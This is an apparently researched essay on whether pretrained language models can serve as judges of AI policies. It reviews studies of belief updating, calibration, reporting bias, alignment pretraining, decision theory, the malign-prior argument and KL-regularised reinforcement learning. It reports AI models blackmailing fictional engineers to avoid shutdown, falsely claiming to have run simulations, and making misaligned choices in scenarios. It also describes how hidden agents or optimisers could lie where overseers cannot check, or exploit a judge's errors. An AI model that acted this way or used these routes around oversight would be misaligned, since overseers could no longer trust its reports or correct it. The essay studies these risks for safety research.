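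Models that reason in writing can also become more convinced of their initial view as they reason. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a model's starting belief predicted how that belief would change. For a Bayesian it does not, so the slope of the change against the starting belief is zero. A slope of 0.1 means that a belief that starts 10 points higher tends to move 1 point further upward at each step of reasoning. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, averaging 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. These results depend on a second model's ratings of the beliefs expressed in the text, but its ratings agreed fairly well with those of people and other models.

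*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports the opposite error, in which reasoning models overreact to new data and largely overwrite their prior beliefs at the first step. The two results are compatible because He and colleagues studied how models respond to their own arguments, while the biochemical study gave models outside data.

*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) found a pattern in such errors. The models' updates resembled Bayes' rule, but a filter that gradually forgets older evidence fitted them better. With the 80% and 20% coins, if the previous toss counts half as much as the latest one, the probability of the 80% coin is 33% after heads then tails, and 67% after tails then heads. Bayes' rule gives 50% in both cases. Forgetting is sensible when the truth keeps changing, as it did in these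 tests, but it would mislead a judge weighing evidence about a fixed fact. The paper also found that the models' priors were often miscalibrated, though changing the prompt corrected this with little computation.

The poker results are worse. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, compared 1,084 beliefs elicited from Llama 3.1 70B with exact calculations. The model gave opponents' "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. Its updates had almost no correlation with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06) and were three to six times too large. The study tested one model from 2024 in one game, so it is weak evidence about current models.

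Filbry and colleagues tested newer models on invented proteins, giving them the prior and the probability of every experimental result. Without reasoning, the models updated badly. With reasoning, the best came close to the exact answers. When the calculation had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the results of simulations it hadn't run, but it did well once it could run code. This shows that a model can apply Bayes' rule to numbers it is given, but an overseer wants the model to supply the numbers as well.

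The Apple study *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measured how far several ways of updating a model's beliefs departed from Bayes' rule. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the tasks than exact Bayesian calculation with the model's own probabilities. The researchers conclude that the model's probabilities describe the world inaccurately. Exact updating carries these errors forward, while a rule of thumb may partly correct them. That correction helps a forecaster, but not an updateless overseer, which scores policies with the uncorrected prior.

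### Where does the inconsistency come from?

Some of the inconsistency is already in the pretrained model's distribution. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested only models without post-training, from five families, and found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently.

The results also depend on whether researchers question a model in one conversation or several, and on whether they read its probabilities for the next word or ask it to state a number. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier findings that, in models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence is better calibrated than word probabilities, though it still tends to be too high. Such models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. An overseer should therefore avoid having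 a model judge a policy that it appears to have written.

Post-training is the third source. The best evidence concerns calibration, not consistency, and a well-calibrated model can still give inconsistent answers to related questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Pretrained models that answered directly, including small ones, were nearly always well calibrated, but many post-trained models were overconfident.

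They attribute this to log-loss, which penalises miscalibration. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, it can lower its loss by shifting some probability to other answers, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. Training on human preferences or rewards doesn't penalise miscalibration in the same way. In one family of models, a version trained on example answers with log-loss stayed fairly well calibrated, while a version trained further on preferences did not. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

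Post-training doesn't have to damage calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that uses a model's own confidence as the reward and improves calibration without reducing accuracy.

An overseer faces a trade-off, because pretrained models are better calibrated, but the reasoning that made Filbry and colleagues' models update correctly usually comes from post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on mathematics problems, even in pretrained models. Those models were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy. An overseer who lets a model reason should therefore be wary of treating the share of samples in which it approves a policy as the probability that the policy is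 good.

Better models reduce some of these problems. In Potash's test, the strongest models were much more consistent than the small, fast ones. Longer reasoning didn't make the models more consistent, though. The two best used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used nearly 17,000. Nakkiran and colleagues also found no link between capability and calibration in pretrained models that answered directly.

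### Can an overseer repair it?

The easiest repair is to ask the question in several wordings and average the answers. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, took 12 answers to each trivia question, either all from one wording or two from each of six. They measured how often a model was more uncertain about a wrong answer than about a right one. Using six wordings raised this rate from 79.2% to 83.6% for the chat version of Llama 2, but only from 87.5% to 88.1% for the pretrained version. Averaging seems to undo some of the damage from post-training, at least in these old models.

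GLM and Gemini had the same average gap in Potash's test. Most of GLM's gap came from rewording, so averaging more samples would shrink it, but much of Gemini's would persist. A fixed correction couldn't remove the persistent gap either, because the errors differed from question to question.

An overseer could ignore direct answers and always build the total from the branches. In Potash's test, this gave the more accurate answer only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, however, reports that for questions about human populations, estimates built from small subgroups often matched data on people more closely than direct estimates did. Building from branches probably helps when a model estimates the parts more accurately than the whole, but an overseer may not know when that is true. A large gap between the direct answer and the total built from branches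 is still a useful warning, because direct answers with gaps above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those with gaps below 0.1. An overseer can check for a gap without knowing the correct answer.

Training can also improve consistency. Kim and colleagues reduced drift without losing accuracy by adding a penalty for it. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommended flights to a user with unknown preferences. A version trained on an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a version trained on the user's true choices. The first version had an advantage because it was trained on the assistant it was scored against, but its internal representations also matched the assistant's beliefs more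 closely. However, the method needs a Bayesian teacher with a suitable prior, and an overseer who already had such a prior for the whole world wouldn't need the language model.

Consistency alone doesn't determine which numbers to change. For rule A, the overseer could keep the two branches and lower the total to 0.45, or keep the total of 0.60 and raise the branches to 0.55 and 0.65. Either repair satisfies the law of total probability, but the first favours rule B and the second favours rule A.

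## What biases would the training data bring into the verdicts?

Probabilities can be perfectly consistent and still all be biased in the same direction. A text model learns how often people write about things rather than how often those things happen.

Suppose 1,000 growers adopt a new heating rule. It works for 950 of them, who each gain 1 unit of utility, and fails for 50, who each lose 15. Its expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 15 = +0.20, so an overseer should approve it. But a ruined crop makes a better story, so suppose 30% of the growers who lost a crop write about it and only 10% of the others do. Readers will then find 15 accounts of failure and 95 of success. A model that learned from these accounts would put the probability of failure at 13.6% and the value of the rule at −1.18, so it would reject the rule even though every account is true.

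Here the text triples the odds of failure, from 1:19 to 3:19. The rule breaks even when the probability of failure is 6.25%, which the model reaches by overstating the odds by only about 27%.

The original greenhouse policy is much less fragile. Heating is worthwhile whenever the probability of frost exceeds 20%. Tripling the odds of frost raises its probability from 50% to 75% after a low reading, and from 1.2% to 3.6% otherwise, so heating only after low readings is still best. The model would have to overstate the odds about 20-fold, or understate them 4-fold, before they favored another policy. An overseer can do this calculation first, then judge whether the model's bias could plausibly be that large.

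### Overreporting of the unusual

People leave most everyday facts unsaid because their readers already know them. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that text therefore mentions likely events too rarely and unlikely ones too often, a pattern known as *reporting bias*. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives an example from earlier research, in which news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycle crashes may be more common.

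*The World of an Octopus* (2021) measured this bias by comparing the colours people say objects usually have with the colours text gives for the same objects. On most measures, text matched people's answers worst for objects with a single typical colour, probably because people rarely write that a banana is yellow.

Larger models partly overcome reporting bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that the large models of the time, such as GPT-3, matched human judgements of typical colour much better than small ones did. This is encouraging for an overseer who asks a current model a direct question. Risk may be harder than colour, though, because many passing remarks imply that bananas are yellow but few texts show how many heating rules worked without incident.

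Scale is less likely to help an overseer who samples stories. A better model matches the frequencies in its training text more closely, so it also reproduces the reporting bias in stories. Fiction makes this worse, because something goes wrong in most plots. She would do better to ask for a frequency ("of 1,000 growers who used this rule, how many lost their crop?") and to supply records that also cover dull outcomes, such as a complete set of insurance files.

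She can measure the bias wherever good statistics exist by comparing the model's odds with the recorded ones. If the model's odds of crop failure are three times too high for known heating rules, she can divide by three for a similar new rule. But the factor will vary by topic, and a model that overstates the odds of a plane crash may understate the odds of a motorcycle crash. She would have no statistics to compare with for a policy unlike anything people have tried.

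### Whose lives and opinions does the text describe?

Some groups also write far more than others. Suppose half of growers live in a rich country and half in a poor one, but those in the rich country write nine of every ten documents. A policy benefits each grower in the rich country by 1 and harms each grower in the poor country by 2. Its true average value is −0.5. Weighting by documents instead gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = +0.7.

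This kind of error is easy to correct when the overseer knows how large each group is. She can ask the model about each group separately and weight the answers by population, as in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*. Reweighting can't help, however, if the model's answers about the poorer growers are unreliable because few of them write, or because they write in a language that its training data mostly leaves out. Then she needs a survey, or more text from those growers.

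For matters of opinion, there may be no correct average to aim for. If the model predicts the overseer's own verdict, it should reflect only her opinions, so any pull towards those of prolific writers is an error. But if the policy affects millions of people, she has to decide whose opinions should count before she can say whether the model is biased.

### What the text says about AI

The training data matter most when the policy under review belongs to an AI. The judging model then has to predict what an AI would do with, for example, control of a power grid. The judging model learned about AIs partly from safety research on deceptive systems and from novels about machines that turn on their makers, and hardly any of this material describes the system under review.

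In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of the effect of such text by comparing four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary text, and the second on ordinary text after a blocklist had removed most documents about AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

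The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own, which is the misaligned choice. The table shows how often the models picked the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Other scenarios |
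|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

On the first set of scenarios, documents about well-behaved AIs cut the odds of a misaligned choice to about an eighth, and removing the AI text nearly halved them. Both effects are larger than the 27% distortion that was enough to reverse the verdict on the heating rule.

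The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding more of them raised the rate by only 6 points, and not at all in scenarios the documents didn't cover. The researchers presented the two answers in both orders, so guessing would score 50%, and the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect confusion. The models are also small, and the researchers couldn't repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

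Still, the test resembles the task an overseer would give a judge. Tice and colleagues designed the scenarios to show how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, and those predictions changed a lot when 1% of the training text was different.

Post-training reduced the differences without removing them. When the prompt also described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had learned from good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

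Anthropic has reported a similar effect in its own, far more capable models. In tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training hadn't covered such situations, and that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to expectations about AI behavior learned in pretraining. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

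Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning. They think the original expectations probably came from science fiction, which is plausible, but the experiments show only that better stories help.

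### Do these effects last?

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models can adopt different values after identical fine-tuning, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* investigated the same hypothesis as Tice and colleagues, with less favourable results. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI study found that the effects tended to disappear when models were later trained to reason, and brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

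Baines and colleagues ran their own experiments on models with up to 110 billion parameters. In an invented world, AI dispatchers assign crews to trading ships, either by a charter of fair rules or by price. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice of crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured price over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

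Both versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation. An overseer therefore has to look at a judge's verdicts to find out how it will treat AI policies, because she can't find out by asking for its opinion of AIs.

These experiments suggest that documents alone are an unreliable way to give an agent good values, because their effect can weaken during later training. This offers little reassurance to someone using a purely pretrained model as a judge, since that model doesn't undergo later training and keeps the documents' full effect.

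### Is suspicion of AIs a mistake?

Whether stories about scheming robots make the judge's verdicts less accurate depends on the agent. They are a poor reason to reject a simple heater controller. But many agents are post-trained versions of models that learned from much the same text as the judge. If that text makes these agents behave worse, the judge's bias against them is partly justified, even though it comes from fiction. If an overseer added documents about well-behaved AIs to the judge's training data to make it less likely to reject agents, the judge would also become less accurate about agents that weren't trained on those documents.

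For the same reason, the 9% in the table is no closer to the truth than the 45%. Nobody knows the right rate for AIs in general, and there may not be one. An overseer can retrain a judge to have whatever expectations she wants, but then its verdict on AI policies largely reflects the expectations she chose.

The bias is easier to measure than to remove. One test is to describe the same policy several times, attributing it to an AI, a human manager or a fixed set of written rules. If the policy would produce the same actions in each case, any difference in the predicted results comes from the label, except where other people would react differently depending on whose policy they thought it was.

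She can also leave less for the judge to predict. If the policy supplies the agent's actions inside the simulation, as in the Gemini Robotics team's tests, the judge's expectations about AIs no longer affect those actions. Those expectations still affect how the other simulated AIs behave and whether the simulated people trust the agent.

### Added, removed and reordered text

Developers also choose what to include, and these choices shape a model's prior without reflecting any new evidence about the world. Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged 9.3% of the main training data, which they replaced by repeating other documents, so the remaining topics gained weight. A developer who filters out violent or low-quality text changes a model's expectations in a similar way, intentionally or not.

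The order of the training documents also had a large effect in Tice and colleagues' experiments, although it would make no difference in Young's ideal version of training. Adding about 500 million tokens of synthetic text at the end of training changed the pretrained model's choices more than spreading roughly ten times as much throughout. Some of a model's prior weights therefore depend on the training schedule, and an overseer would have no reason to endorse that dependence.

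Machine-written training text introduces the biases of the models that wrote it. Six language models wrote Tice and colleagues' 15 million synthetic documents, and a language model wrote Anthropic's stories. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has used the techniques they describe on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone who wants a judge without deliberately planted expectations about AI would need a version of the model saved before that training.

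Training matched models with and without a given source is the most direct way to measure its effect, but each of Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours to train on a high-end chip. Outsiders often can't run this comparison at all because, as Baines and colleagues note, developers don't always publish how they generate and mix their data.

### Views on Newcomb-like problems

Training text also contains arguments about decision theory. An agent rewarded by a judge's scores may take on the judge's decision theory, so it matters which one the judge learned.

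In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions, now called DTBench, on Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents or predictors do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models' scores on DTBench, says that 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers and 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The 2024 study found that more capable models were more likely to favour taking one box, as evidential decision theory recommends. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

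LLMs agree about Newcomb's problem much more than people do. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post, asked seven leading models from early 2026, and all of them took one box. It cites surveys in which the public splits about evenly, and a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which the most common answer, at 39%, was to take both boxes. The post rests on a few conversations with each model, but *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* found the same unanimity in 2025.

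One explanation for the one-boxing is that LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular, supplies much of the text on Newcomb's problem. A commenter on the 2025 post pointed out that some models called the predictor "Omega", as LessWrong's contributors do and few philosophers would. Models may also one-box because they reasoned their way to it, or because post-training rewarded answers that sound cooperative. These explanations are hard to separate because the models in both posts had already been post-trained as assistants.

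A variation in the 2026 post, which cut the prize in the opaque box from $1 million to $1,001, suggests that some of the answers are habits. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, even evidential decision theory favours taking both boxes, with an expected payoff of $1,010 against $991 for taking one. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. According to the post, switching suggests that a model wasn't reasoning from principle, but the expected payoffs favour switching unless the predictor is almost perfect. Grok calculated the same totals as DeepSeek and still took one box.

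Models also disagree when the problem changes. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma after telling each how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change coming by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its highest cooperation rate, 70%, at a similarity of 80%, but never cooperated at 100%. Each setting had only ten samples, so small differences mean little, but these are large. If the models judged policies as they played, GPT-5.4 mini would reject a policy of cooperating with exact copies and six others would approve it.

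Later training can change these leanings. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself. The training method compared each attempt with others in the same batch, which favoured defection. Although this training included no philosophy, after 70 steps Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as correct. Of its DTBench answers that had matched only evidential decision theory, a net 32% switched to matching only causal decision theory. The set-up was artificial, and the experimenters doubt that developers would use anything so direct.

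An overseer can use DTBench to measure a judge's leaning, within limits. In a discussion under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the benchmark's makers say that some attitude questions are confounded, because a model can give the "causal" answer without accepting causal decision theory. One-boxing also doesn't show whether a model would pay Omega after the coin lands tails, since evidential decision theory favours one-boxing but not paying. An updateless overseer would have to ask about paying separately.

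This bias is easier to correct than the others, because the overseer can choose the decision theory herself, use the model only for the probabilities its formula requires, and do the calculation outside the model. The bias still affects the model's predictions of what other AIs will do, but those predictions may be accurate, since many of those AIs will share it.

### Aren't the alternatives biased too?

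A human overseer follows the same news and watches the same films, so she probably also overestimates how common plane crashes are. The universal prior avoids reporting bias, but it depends on a programming language that somebody has to choose. Tripling the odds of an outcome is equivalent to shortening its program by 1.6 bits relative to the alternative, and the eightfold effect of the AI documents is equivalent to about 3 bits. Switching programming languages can easily change the relative lengths of two programs by more than that.

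This is a good reply to anyone who rejects pretrained models for not being neutral, because none of the alternatives is neutral either. The models' biases are also easier to study. Researchers can retrain a model without a certain kind of text and see what changes, which they can't do with a person. They can also use statistics to find a threefold error about crop failures, but not to show that a universal prior is defined with the wrong programming language.

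The reply is weaker as a defence of using the model in place of the overseer. Demski's rule uses her beliefs, even though some are wrong, because the agent is supposed to serve her. That reason doesn't apply to errors that come from a blocklist or a training schedule. These errors also affect more people's verdicts. One person's exaggerated fear of plane crashes affects only her own verdicts, and other people's errors may partly cancel it. If thousands of overseers use the same model, its errors will bias all their verdicts in the same direction, and taking more samples won't average them out.

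## Can the verdicts be trusted where nobody can check them?

Insurance records can reveal a model's errors about crop failures, but no records exist for policies that nobody has adopted. Training compares a model's predictions with existing data, while a verdict on a policy also depends on situations without precedent and on branches that never happen, such as the one where Omega's coin lands heads.

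A model's error can go unnoticed even in an ordinary choice between two policies. Suppose a model gives a crop a 90% chance of surviving under rule A and a 20% chance under rule B, so the overseer picks A. Over the following years 90% of crops survive, and the model's record looks perfect. Rule B might have saved 99% of them, but she never tries it, so the mistake adds nothing to the model's log-loss. She could test rule B in a few greenhouses, but she can't do the same with a policy whose failure would be irreversible.

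*Notes on Learning the Prior* explains why Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects errors on questions nobody can check to be systematic. A model that learns from answers people can check might learn to predict what is true, or what will satisfy the checkers. Both produce the same answers wherever the checkers know the truth. Predicting what will satisfy the checkers may be simpler, since it involves only things people can verify, and training tends to favour simple solutions. If an overseer then asks about a policy's effects in fifty years, the model might give whichever forecast a present-day reader would find most convincing.

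### Agents inside a prior

Christiano also worries about deliberate errors. He first made this argument about the universal prior, and Mark Xu works through it in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

The argument starts from the fact that a broad prior contains other priors. Xu imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times, so a program of 1,000 letters takes 10,000. But Python has a command, exec, that runs any text in quotation marks as ordinary code. Letters inside the quotation marks need typing only once, so the same program takes only about 1,040. Nearly every short program in this version therefore begins by switching to a better language. In the same way, if random programs are a poor guide to the world, the hypothesis that best predicts the data may be a program that contains a better method of prediction.

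Some of these programs may contain agents, because the rules of a universe can be very short and intelligent life might evolve in it. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. He guesses that it might take 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000, to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading the output. He thinks the observations behind any important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information.

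Agents in such a universe might want to influence others. If they work out that someone elsewhere is using a universal prior to make decisions, they can broadcast predictions of that person's observations, and their universe gains weight when the predictions are right. They don't need to predict well everywhere. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the agents' own universe. Ignoring the other universes gives the agents an advantage of 20 to 30 bits, and considering only the most important one in a thousand decisions adds another 10.

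Once the agents have enough weight, they can make a false prediction at a time they choose. This requires no extra code, because the plan follows from their goals.

Suppose the agents' program is 10 bits shorter than the best direct description of our world, so it has 1,024 times the weight. This ratio stays the same as long as both predict equally well. The overseer then asks how likely a policy is to turn out well. The direct program predicts 1% and the agents' program predicts 99%, so the combined prediction is 98.9%.

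If she adopts the policy and it fails, the agents' advantage shrinks from 1,024 to about 10, and a second such lie would leave the direct program with roughly ten times their weight. Dominance therefore limits how often they can lie about things she observes. But a lie that persuades her to reject a good policy doesn't reduce their weight, since she never sees what the policy would have done. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) makes the same point about false predictions of options the decision-maker is unlikely to choose.

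### Would the agents really win?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject the argument. The agents have to pick our world, and the place in it where the data come from, out of all the worlds they might target. Specifying that choice takes them as many bits as a direct description would. The agents' one advantage is that they concentrate on important worlds that someone could exploit. But a program could specify, without simulating any agents, that the data come from such a world, and Cohen and Hutter claim that this program would be much shorter. They add that if the agents' program were the simpler explanation, people should also believe that something like a demon has been feeding them a lifetime of observations.

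Wyeth had long been sceptical too, but partly changed his mind. Solomonoff's hypotheses describe a stream of observations, with no built-in assumption that a predictor inside the world is making them. A direct program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a robot's camera rather than the inside of a star. Agents who care only about influencing decision-makers can do without some of those bits.

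The dispute is about whether it takes less code to define an important decision-maker or to define a universe in which beings evolve who understand that concept. Wyeth can't tell, and he lists other obstacles to the universal prior being malign. The universe must produce life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes and perhaps coordinate with rivals who want the same. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. That seems reasonable, though an overseer would want stronger evidence before using the prior for an irreversible decision.

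The problem may not be specific to Solomonoff induction. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review under Xu's post, thinks the problem arises if a reasoner prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and is intelligent enough to work out what kinds of beings might be simulating it. She thinks the argument could therefore apply to neural networks.

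### What changes for a trained network

The first step of Christiano's argument normally happens when a network is trained. A network with random weights predicts badly, and training builds a much better predictor inside it. For example, language models develop in-context learning, a way of learning from their input that nobody programmed. But a better predictor doesn't necessarily have goals of its own.

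A network can't simulate a universe, because it does only a limited amount of calculation for each word. The blogger nostalgebraist similarly argues in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) that anyone who needs predictions in a reasonable time will favour fast programs, and that a program that must simulate whole galaxies before reaching the relevant prediction is extremely slow. Kosoy's version of the argument avoids this objection, because an intelligent reasoner could estimate what such beings would want without simulating them.

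That leaves goal-directed agents small enough to fit inside the network. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post notes that if a predictor used its computing power with perfect efficiency, no predictor inside it could do better, but real predictors aren't that efficient. Penalising slow programs may not help much either. Xu cites Evan Hubinger's argument that a fast program may work by searching for a second program. Keeping that search quick can mean accepting a slower second program, which could use some of its computing time for other goals.

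Cohen and Hutter disagree, arguing that such an agent would have to understand the outside world to predict people but would have no reason to think its own choices affect that world. For example, the choices of a subroutine that decides which parts of the input to examine have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to, so the simplest theory of what they do covers only effects within that calculation. A theory that also included effects on the world would be more complex and wouldn't improve the subroutine's predictions. This is a good reason to doubt that prediction alone produces schemers, but like Christiano's argument it relies on a judgement about which theory is simpler.

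If a judging model did contain an agent with other aims, that agent would have little trouble telling when nobody could check its verdicts, because questions about hypothetical policies look different from questions whose answers someone will soon know.

According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct for the advanced AI systems people will actually build. For pretrained models, ignorance of unfamiliar situations seems a more immediate problem than hidden agents, and that ignorance becomes dangerous when something else exploits it.

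### Staying close to trusted behaviour

An overseer might try to avoid judging unfamiliar policies at all by requiring agents to behave much as a trusted person would. Developers do something similar when they reward a language model for good answers but penalise it for departing from the pretrained version. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*,

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / β(a)),

where π(a) is the agent's probability for behaviour a and β(a) is the pretrained model's. If the pretrained model gives some behaviour a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that always behaves that way pays about 10 bits. If the pretrained model gives it no probability, the penalty is infinite.

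β only imitates the trusted person. Suppose she would never open a certain valve, but the imitator gives opening it a probability of 1%. The imitation is excellent by the usual measure, KL(person ‖ imitator), with an error of about 0.01 bits. An agent that copies the imitator exactly receives no penalty, yet it opens the valve 1% of the time, so its divergence from the person, KL(agent ‖ person), is infinite.

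Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that this gap can be large enough to defeat the constraint. Their imitator ξ is a Solomonoff-style predictor that has observed a trusted person's actions. Let U be the agent's utility function, x the history so far, and E an event that is happening for the first time. Choose any value v below the best that any policy could achieve according to ξ. Then some policy π is worth more than v and, up to a constant factor for the units, satisfies

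KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(x)).

K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and d is a small constant. The last term appears because the policy needs that number for its search. In words, an agent can pursue U almost as well as possible after any simple new event, for a small total penalty.

The proof pairs each hypothesis about the person with a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts that the person will start maximising U. If its program is 20 bits longer, the twin has at least about a millionth of the original's weight. The data can't reduce that fraction, because E has never happened and the two have always made the same predictions. When E happens, the agent can act like the twin from then on, with a one-off penalty of at most 20 bits.

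The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data makes new events harder to find, since the simplest ones will already have happened, but the difficulty grows very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

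This matters for policy approval because in the theorem, a policy's value is measured by the predictor's own beliefs, as it is when an overseer uses a pretrained model as the judge. Something unprecedented will almost certainly happen over an agent's lifetime.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model then close to the state of the art. The pretrained version played a student, and a copy they trained with rewards played the teacher. The teacher's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, which a small sentiment model scored from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, over which the teacher had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

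With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counts as a neutral reply and scores 0.5. The teacher used most of the budget on the first few silences, after which the pretrained model was likely to continue with more. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and so more reward. With 10 nats, it moved towards silence but couldn't always achieve it.

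OpenAI's GPT-3.5 compared the teachers' behaviour in pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model and 10-nat teacher | Pretrained model, 84.7% | Pretrained model, 71.0% |
| Pretrained model and 20-nat teacher | Pretrained model, 88.7% | Pretrained model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

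A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to adopt any behaviour that the pretrained model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was exploiting the model's errors about how people behave. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silences were about as frequent as in shorter ones for the 10-nat teacher and more frequent for the 20-nat teacher.

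The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a small budget can be enough for an agent to switch lastingly to simple behaviour that real people rarely show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, and the unhelpful silence it produced is far less harmful than a catastrophe. They did only seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little.

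The 2025 conference version, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, keeps the same central claim. Cohen and Hutter's later paper clarifies where the danger lies, because it argues that a good imitator is probably safe when nothing is optimising against it. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. (This is less reassuring about situations that no human has faced, where there is nothing to imitate.)

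A judging model may likewise be safe when an overseer uses it to score three policies people proposed, but unsafe when an AI searches for the highest-scoring policy. Suppose all the candidates are equally good, and the model's valuation errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100. On average, the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates will look about $324 better than it is, and the best-scoring of a million about $486 better. Demski's case for policy approval relied on this kind of large search. A search that builds policies to suit the judge, as the teacher's training did, could find much larger errors.

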